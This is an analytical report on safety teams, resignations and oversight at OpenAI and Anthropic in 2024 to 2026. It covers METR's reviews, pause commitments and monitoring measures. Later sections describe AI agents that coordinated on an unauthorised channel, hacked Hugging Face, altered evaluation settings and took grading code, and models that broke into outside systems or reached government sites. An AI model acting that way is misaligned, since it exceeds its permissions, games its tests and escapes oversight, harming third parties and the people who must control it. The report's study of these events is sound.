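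Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep improving to match each new model. They wanted more emphasis on rigorous testing of models under development and less on theoretical ways of making future models safe. A reasonable person could take their side in this disagreement about research, but in the passages Kahn reports, they did not answer the complaint about computing power.

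Later that month OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board. Altman and three other directors sat on the committee, and the four of them made up half of the board it advised.

Salib, a law professor, thinks the resignations are strong evidence against OpenAI. Salib argues that OpenAI was the best place to work for someone worried about dangerous AI, because it offered the best models to study and a good position from which to raise the alarm. Such people would leave only if the company had clearly given up supporting their work. Salib considers the possibility that the team had become unnecessary and its leaders resented losing status, but points out that both leaders could have moved to prestigious jobs making OpenAI's models more capable. Even if executives had honestly changed their minds about the danger, Salib thinks closing the team ten months after founding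 it was irresponsible.

Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor with its own frontier models, and Sutskever founded a new company, so the claim that only OpenAI would have suited them is weak. Their departures show that two well-informed people had lost confidence in OpenAI as a place to do safety work, which is serious, but not that OpenAI had abandoned safety altogether.

### Counting the people who left

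The best-known figure for the wider loss of safety staff comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and about 16 were left as of August 2024. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" rather than leaving together, and a "chilling effect" on those who tried to publish research about the risks.

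Goldman's list of people who left includes Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman, another cofounder. Schulman had been at OpenAI for almost nine years and, as Fortune (2024) reported, moved to Anthropic to focus on alignment and hands-on technical work. He expressed confidence in OpenAI when he left, so not everyone on the list resigned in protest.

Kokotajlo's estimate is limited because it came from a single critic who had left four months earlier, and because the total depends on whom he counted. Superalignment alone still had about 25 people in May, so a total of 30 must leave out most of those working on the safety of current products. Kokotajlo also said that some who stayed had joined other teams where they could continue similar projects. Goldman does not give the turnover among OpenAI's other researchers in the same months, which a fair comparison would need. In the statement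 Goldman quotes, OpenAI's spokesperson did not dispute the numbers and said the company was proud of its safety record.

Some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, think the fear of human extinction from AI is overblown, and they might not regard a smaller AGI safety staff as a loss. OpenAI could hardly defend a smaller staff on those grounds, because its own 2023 announcement had said that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction.

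### The later teams

Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI. His team studied how the company and society should prepare for AGI. OpenAI moved the team's economists under a new chief economist and the rest of its staff to other teams. According to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024), Brundage objected to growing restrictions on what he could publish and thought that people would take warnings more seriously from someone outside the industry.

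Brundage left on much better terms than Leike. Altman commented on a draft of the farewell essay, and OpenAI offered money, computing credits and early access to models for Brundage's future research. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI and that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial, but still encouraged people to work there. Meyer also writes that Brundage's job had shrunk as OpenAI hired senior policy staff with political experience, as happens to early employees at many fast-growing companies.

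A month before that resignation, Altman had put Joshua Achiam in charge of a new Mission Alignment team. According to Data Phoenix, the team helped explain the company's mission to staff and the public, and checked that internal operations were consistent with it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and Gizmodo both call it Superalignment's successor, but it did a different job and had no comparable research programme. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that OpenAI had closed the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Achiam became "chief futurist", a post that lasted about five months.

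Achiam left in July 2026 after nearly nine years at the company. AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarises a Wired report, says Achiam told staff that no single incident had led him to leave and planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major companies. The same week, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told colleagues he was also leaving. OpenAI had just put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research executive who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. Sandhini Agarwal, who had also led safety teams, left that month, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, followed in August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

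OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether a fourth team, Preparedness, still exists. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI removed the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024, and a later leader also left the role. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams now hold the separate responsibilities, so they disagree mainly about whether that arrangement is still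 a team.

| Team | How long it lasted | Where the staff went |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | About 25 people, to other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Closed October 2024 | To other teams, with the economists under the chief economist |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Seven people, to other teams |
| Preparedness | Disputed since July 2026 | Leaders for each type of risk, under the head of safety |

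### Separate or distributed

OpenAI defends this arrangement by arguing that a separate safety team can be easy to ignore. According to ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the 2026 merger would give safety work an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A researcher who helps design a model's training can prevent a problem that a reviewer would not find until just before launch, when fixing it is expensive and staff want to release the model.

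After OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team in 2024, several AI safety experts outside the company also told The Information that separating the team from other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it encouraged an "us-versus-them" attitude. The General Electric engineers at Peach Bottom faced similar resentment.

Superalignment's history supports OpenAI's position. Executives refused the team's requests even though it was separate, had a famous leader and had been publicly promised resources. The 2023 announcement also gave it no power over launches. Closing the team therefore removed less authority than its name might suggest, but it did end a concentrated research effort on a problem OpenAI had called unsolved.

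The objection is that people who report to the head of research will find it harder to stop what the research department wants to do. This is consistent with INSAG's advice that large nuclear operators keep an independent safety unit. Constantin adds that when each type of risk has a different owner, no single team sees all the risks together. An AI agent's escape from a test environment, for instance, may involve both poor alignment and dangerous hacking skills, and each owner could assume the other was dealing with it. OpenAI responds that Jain oversees them all, but Jain was an interim appointment in July and reported to Glaese, who also runs research.

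A company could combine the two designs by placing most safety staff in product and research teams while keeping a small independent group with the power to delay a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews risks under the company's safety framework, has been close to this. By 2025 the group's leaders served one-year terms, which the company said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. One-year terms leave little time to learn the job and win an argument with an executive, especially for a leader who will soon need a new post in the same company.

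In 2024 OpenAI dispersed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams when their leaders resigned, which looks more like a response to losing those leaders than a plan to give their staff more influence. In 2026 it closed Mission Alignment while Achiam was still there, and it gave a rationale for merging safety with research. Integration is therefore more believable as a deliberate policy in 2026 than in 2024, though not necessarily a good one.

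### What evidence would settle it

If spreading safety staff around the company gives them more influence, they should be delaying launches at least as often as before. OpenAI does not publish a record of when they asked for a delay and what executives decided, which would be the most useful evidence. Meyer reports that staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o, a major 2024 model, before its launch, which suggests that the schedule took priority over testing in that case.

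OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an alarm system that monitors models during training and testing. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This gives safety staff real power to stop work, which they share with the researchers doing that work, but it does not establish who can delay a launch.

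Computing power should be the easiest of these things to report, because OpenAI already budgets it every quarter, but the company has never published the share that goes to alignment research. In August 2026 it said that the expanded monitoring used about 20 per cent of the computing power needed to run the models being monitored. This is a different quantity from the 2023 pledge, and it could be a large or small part of the company's total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that OpenAI did not say how much of its computing power the monitoring covers. Monitoring also catches bad behaviour in existing models, whereas the pledge was meant to support research on how to align much more capable ones.

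The public record shows length of service only for the best-known people. Schulman and Achiam each stayed for almost nine years, Brundage for more than six and Heidecke for about five. OpenAI could plainly keep experienced safety staff for a long time, but their teams and posts were much less durable. Superalignment lasted ten months, Mission Alignment lasted about sixteen, and Heidecke spent two years as head of safety systems. People who stay through several reorganisations keep their technical knowledge, but they have to regain influence over budgets and decisions each time.

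Turnover was also high among executives who did not work on safety. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy all left in the summer of 2026, and one of Axios's sources called the departures an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. To show that safety staff in particular were giving up, one would need to compare their resignation rate with that of OpenAI's other researchers with similar experience, and to know how many of the people OpenAI reassigned in 2024 and 2026 still work on safety. OpenAI has the records needed for both but has not published them.

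## Anthropic and its critics from within

Jan Leike and John Schulman left OpenAI in 2024 and joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, with Dario Amodei as chief executive, and recruited people who worried about the dangers of AI. The company is therefore a good test of whether such leaders and staff are enough to keep a company cautious. It now has some of the strongest models in the world. On 19 November 2026 it completed the largest stock market debut on record, raising $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Earlier that year, it dropped a promise to stop training under certain conditions, and several employees issued public warnings as they left.

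### The argument for a careful company at the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains the reasoning behind Anthropic's founding, starting from the view that the danger from AI depends on how developers train, test and guard their models. Several companies can build powerful AI, so one company's refusal would not stop it from being built. A careful company with strong models can develop better safety methods and publish them. It can also set industry norms by example, and lawmakers are more likely to listen to it.

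Access to strong models matters because researchers can learn less from weak ones. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei compares safety research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from how current models deceive and cheat, which the 2023 models could not do in any significant way.

Amodei calls the effect on other companies a "Race to the Top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in saying this, but rivals have copied Anthropic. It published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind the next May, although the British government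 was also asking companies for such policies at the time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the recruiting tactic but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever they think it wants to hear, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits value (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback, since the lead that gives a company the most influence over the others also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards AI far more capable than people. The first race does not justify the second if even the best practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes.

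Roger Dearnaley put the case for staying in the race into numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance when another company does, stopping alone is a bad bet. This conclusion assumes that Anthropic really is that much safer than its rivals and that its presence doesn't make them more reckless. If Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first, staying in the race raises the chance of a good outcome from 60 to 70 per cent. But if the extra competition lowers the rivals' figure from 60 to 40, the overall chance falls back to 60 per cent, the same as if Anthropic had stayed out.

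### The promise to pause

The 2023 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each requiring certain safeguards. The levels were loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised, without waiting for its competitors to do the same, to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle, and to resume only when the safeguards were adequate. The policy resembled the error budgets that Kroll and colleagues admire at Google, because leaders decided in advance what they would give up under pressure.

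The third version, from February 2026, dropped the promise. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, lists this change among nine criticisms that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He says the new policy abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. He also complains that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its main policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework". That framework has no binding rules for models used only inside the company, where models help to build their successors.

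Amodei replied to Calvin in October and defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. The concern is reasonable, since rules written for the models of 2023 could halt harmless work on newer ones or miss a danger that nobody had foreseen. Another reason is the founding argument that a careful company that stops alone gives up its influence to less careful ones. But that was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise anyway. Pausing was a remote prospect then but a real one by 2026. Anthropic kept the promise while it demanded little, so the 2023 policy is weak evidence of leadership commitment, and its removal counts against the company.

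The change also weakened the position of safety staff. An employee who thought the safeguards were inadequate could once point to a published promise, but now has to persuade the company's leaders. They may well agree, and Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

Anthropic still sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company that can revise its thresholds as its models approach them needs someone else to check the changes. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body meant to protect the company's public mission, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but did not use it.

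Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, says the trust can override the company on safety, even by stopping a release. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told The Verge that the trustees have no authority over daily decisions. One former employee doubted that the trust had "any meaningful power".

### METR's assessment

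Outside checks came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. In May 2026, it reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI speeding up AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It objected, among other things, to Anthropic's reliance on a survey about how its models were being used, because the survey had a small sample and imprecise questions.

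This subject is important because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. If each generation arrives sooner than the last, safety staff have less time to study each one before the next replaces it.

METR then looked more closely, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

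Much of the published evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. On this index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

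METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was defensible word for word, but it made it sound certain that the speed-up was below two.

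The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy contains an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been passed (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

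METR published these findings on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The announcement came in an amended S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Its policy covers both expected and observed acceleration, so the company could accept that it had met the threshold without withdrawing what it had said in August.

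This was a concession, and the timing suggests that METR's work contributed to it. Anthropic's upcoming share sale probably contributed too, because investors can sue a company over misleading statements in such a filing. INPO's nuclear inspectors likewise had the most influence at Peach Bottom when a regulator with legal powers was also involved. METR cannot stop a training run, and no agency licenses training runs.

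Anthropic also controlled what METR could publish. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic redacted nothing. The November terms were better for METR, which could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. But METR had seen far more sensitive material, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The stated purpose, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate safety reason but also a commercial one, and readers who cannot see the evidence cannot tell how much each contributed.

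### Four people who left

Mrinank Sharma, Joe Benton, Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic in 2026 and publicly explained why. Sharma and Benton had worked on safety, Coxon and Zarkesh on training models and making them more capable.

Sharma's last day was 9 February, after about two years at the company. Sharma had helped build defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and written one of the first safety cases for AI. In the resignation letter, published in *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma praises colleagues' kindness and willingness to make difficult decisions, but also writes that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma gives no example, though a footnote refers to two internal documents that explain the point, one of them about using transparency and accountability inside the company to strengthen its safety mission. Confidentiality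 agreements prevented Sharma from sharing the documents, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the complaint is.

Benton left the safety team in late August and announced plans to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, and Benton thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe. Benton calls for outside checks on all the companies: more disclosure about how fast models are improving, stricter reporting of incidents and near misses, minimum standards for safety frameworks, and independent assessors to verify that companies meet them.

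Coxon resigned on 7 September after three years on training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Coxon's post: "Neither company is acting responsibly." In Coxon's view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to be as careful. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left two months before receiving any of the shares that came with the job. Giving up that money makes the allegations hard to dismiss as self-serving, though it does not make them true. The post had more than 115 million views within days, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, later drew on it when urging safety staff to leave the frontier companies.

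Zarkesh joined in October 2024 and came to lead a research infrastructure team before quitting around the end of August. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) makes the most developed argument of the four and directs it at Anthropic's founding idea. Zarkesh argues that if you believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead becomes a moral duty. Any safety measure that might slow the company then needs a very strong justification, and compromises become easier to justify.

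According to Zarkesh, Anthropic's strategy drifted in stages. The company was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh cites the promise to pause, which Anthropic removed, as one of the safety policies that gave way to competition. Each step could look reasonable to people who had accepted the one before, much as NASA's engineers came to accept damaged seals on the space shuttle.

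Zarkesh adds that the company has an incentive to think badly of its competitors. The more trustworthy OpenAI seems, the weaker the safety case for racing against it. Employees have a similar personal incentive, because people who think of themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work may do harm. Zarkesh did not see the extent of this bias until after leaving.

The letter does not establish how much Anthropic has sped up the race. Zarkesh believes Anthropic pushed OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement and helped Chinese companies, which train their own models on Claude's outputs. Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the field, but neither he nor Zarkesh estimates by how much, and the other companies had strong reasons to hurry anyway. METR measured Anthropic's own pace but not its effect on rivals. The letter is better evidence of how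 Anthropic's strategy changed, because Zarkesh worked there for almost two years of that change, though not during its earliest stage.

Four departures are too few to show whether safety staff were leaving at an unusual rate, and Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic. None of the four accuses colleagues of not caring. Sharma, Benton and Coxon describe people who know the danger and feel unable to act on it, and Zarkesh thinks that their good intentions make it harder to slow down. Hiring people who worry about safety seems to have given Anthropic a staff that understands the risks, without freeing it from competition.

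### Dissent from people who stayed

Coxon's resignation was unusual because current employees publicly supported parts of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and personally estimated the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

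Two team leaders gave the public bad news under their own names, weeks before their employer planned to sell shares. This is good evidence of what James Reason calls a reporting culture. By contrast, most of the people who described the shortage of computing power on OpenAI's Superalignment team did so anonymously.

But Hubinger and Marks were not disagreeing with their chief executive about the danger. Amodei had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and he regularly warns of the risks in essays. The estimate is not extreme among AI researchers either. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of AI. A harder test of the culture would be whether an employee could publicly oppose a particular training run or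 release, keep the job and later be promoted. Nolan does not report Hubinger or Marks opposing a particular run or release in their posts.

The company's official statements were less frank. Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and in a letter to Congress Anthropic blamed a faulty test setup and not the models' own aims. The letter was also on Calvin's list. Anthropic later retreated from it, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. The company had given legislators a reassuring account of a specific near miss, though candor about such incidents is more useful to a regulator than its staff's candor about extinction in general.

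Open dissent can also become routine. Staff who say every day that their industry may kill everyone, but keep working in it, may gradually stop treating the warning as a reason to change anything. Reason's learning culture requires an organisation to act on what its people report, and at Anthropic such action depended largely on Amodei.

### What Amodei asked of everyone and what Anthropic did alone

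Amodei published his September essay within a week of Coxon's resignation. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had pursued a goal nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

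The essay proposed three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators, called embedded assessors, access similar to an employee's so they could check whether each company kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help because some agreements between competitors may be illegal. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the embedded assessors.

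Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the call, and Axios reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported it. A chief executive risks little by endorsing a slowdown that would bind everyone, because no company has to move first. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern may be genuine, but objects that a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares should not set the pace for the rest.

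In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation and listed what Anthropic had begun to do without waiting for a law. Nolan (2026) gives most of the details in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The table compares the two.

| Measure | Proposed for every frontier company | What Anthropic did alone |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | A legal requirement, with access like an employee's | Began working with them, and kept the right to redact what METR published |
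| Wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Perhaps 60 to 90 days | A trial of 14 days |
| Slowing development | Blocking models that reach dangerous abilities without matching safeguards | Delayed the training of one model by at least six weeks |
| Staff | No equivalent in the five principles | Moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow |

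The embedded assessors are a real concession, because they let outsiders see data that competitors would pay a great deal for. But METR had started at Anthropic a month before the September essay, so the pledge extended existing work. The waiting period is the weakest item, since 14 days is less than a quarter of even the shorter period Amodei wants the law to require.

Moving staff is harder to fake. The people who moved came mainly from the teams that train and run the models, and they will stay in their new roles indefinitely. The second group includes several senior leaders. Unlike OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power, this commitment includes a number that embedded assessors could check. But someone who has spent years making models more capable will need time to become a good safety researcher.

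### What the delay cost and what caused it

Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

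Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One day's price is poor evidence of what the delay will cost, since the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and rumours of a breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated over the weekend. But the rise is some evidence that a newly public company can slow down without an immediate fall in its share price. Critics quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) expected the stock market listing to test the company's commitment, and a longer delay would be a better test.

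Some readers suspected that the sacrifice was smaller than it looked. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the next six weeks on the later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably produce a whistleblower. Figures for how Anthropic used its computing power before and during the delay would settle the question.

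The delay followed months of criticism. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. A few days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. On the day trading began, more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, and Coxon was among the speakers. Amodei said the company had delayed on its own initiative and not because of any safety or security incident. The protest is unlikely to have been decisive, since Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining in November and probably made the decision before or around then.

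A comparison with OpenAI weakens the case that a campaign aimed at Anthropic in particular caused its delay. OpenAI also paused training in the autumn, after its own security failures, so alarm about what the newest models could do affected both companies. In his September essay, Amodei gives the Hugging Face attack as a main reason for slowing down, and Anthropic's own models had broken into outside systems. Critics may have made the delay more likely, but the incidents and the faster pace of research are enough to explain it without them.

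Amodei had defended Anthropic's wider record in October, before announcing the delay. Amodei's reply to Calvin listed decisions from the past year as good for safety and bad for business: its support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular; its strict filters on biology questions; its decision to hold back a model called Mythos; its refusal to sell to companies based in China; and its dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice.

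Calvin's list also contains entries of the opposite kind, such as deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei described these as ordinary business that predated the call for pacing. They are also what makes the pace so fast, and the measures in Amodei's November essay do not undo them. Another entry is Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better too, and he wrote in a footnote to the November essay that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could slow down for longer than six weeks without giving up its founding purpose. The company has said that it could extend the delay if, by January, it is not satisfied with its progress on the model's safety and security.

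## OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited the attack as a main reason for the whole industry to slow down, but OpenAI had to answer for it. Over the next four months, OpenAI paused training twice, cancelled a launch and agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company. Some of these steps burdened OpenAI much more than others, and outsiders can check only a few of them.

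### The attack and the investigation

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They reached a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the model behind most of this activity was a research prototype the company never intended to release.

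OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and METR (the nonprofit that later assessed Anthropic), to investigate. Three of their researchers spent six days at the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. It also stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

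Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the outside investigators' review to events between 7 and 13 July. By OpenAI's own account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers on 19 July, six days after that period ended. They also changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

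Fortune also reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face, and even a good reporting culture can't help when nobody has noticed a problem. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one we get.

### What OpenAI did next

The table lists the main steps in order. The last column gives what came before each step, which is not necessarily what caused it.

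| Date in 2026 | Step | Cost to OpenAI | Can outsiders check it? | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run | About two weeks of some training | No | The attack and the publicity about it |
| 16 September | Disclosed six more incidents and set reporting deadlines | Embarrassment, and possible use in court | They can read the reports but cannot see what is missing | The attack, then resignations and public alarm |
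| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Less than two weeks of its most important work | No | The same alarm, and a new security failure |
| 28 September | Published guidelines on safety cases | Little, until they hold up a training run | Only assessors whom OpenAI allows to read the cases | Both pauses |
| 28 September | Cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | A finished model and an October launch | The cancellation, but not the test results | Warnings from its own researchers, with a White House meeting due the next day |
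| 16 November | Announced embedded assessors | Some secrecy and staff time | Partly, through the assessors' reports | A similar pledge by Anthropic |
| 18 November | Described its controls from training to release | Less convenient research | Only if assessors test the controls | Criticism of the assessors' limited access, and a lawsuit by California |

### Two pauses in training

OpenAI attributed the August pause to the attack and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework.

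Axios said the August pause lasted two weeks. It delayed GPT-6 Astra only briefly, as OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September.

The second pause covered more of the company's work. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that OpenAI had just disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and OpenAI itself would judge when that condition was met.

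OpenAI has since said that pausing set it back against competitors. That is plausible, but the two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and the first affected only part of the training.

The company was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position loses less money by pausing training, because it can use the idle machines to serve paying customers. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did this without seeing its internal records.

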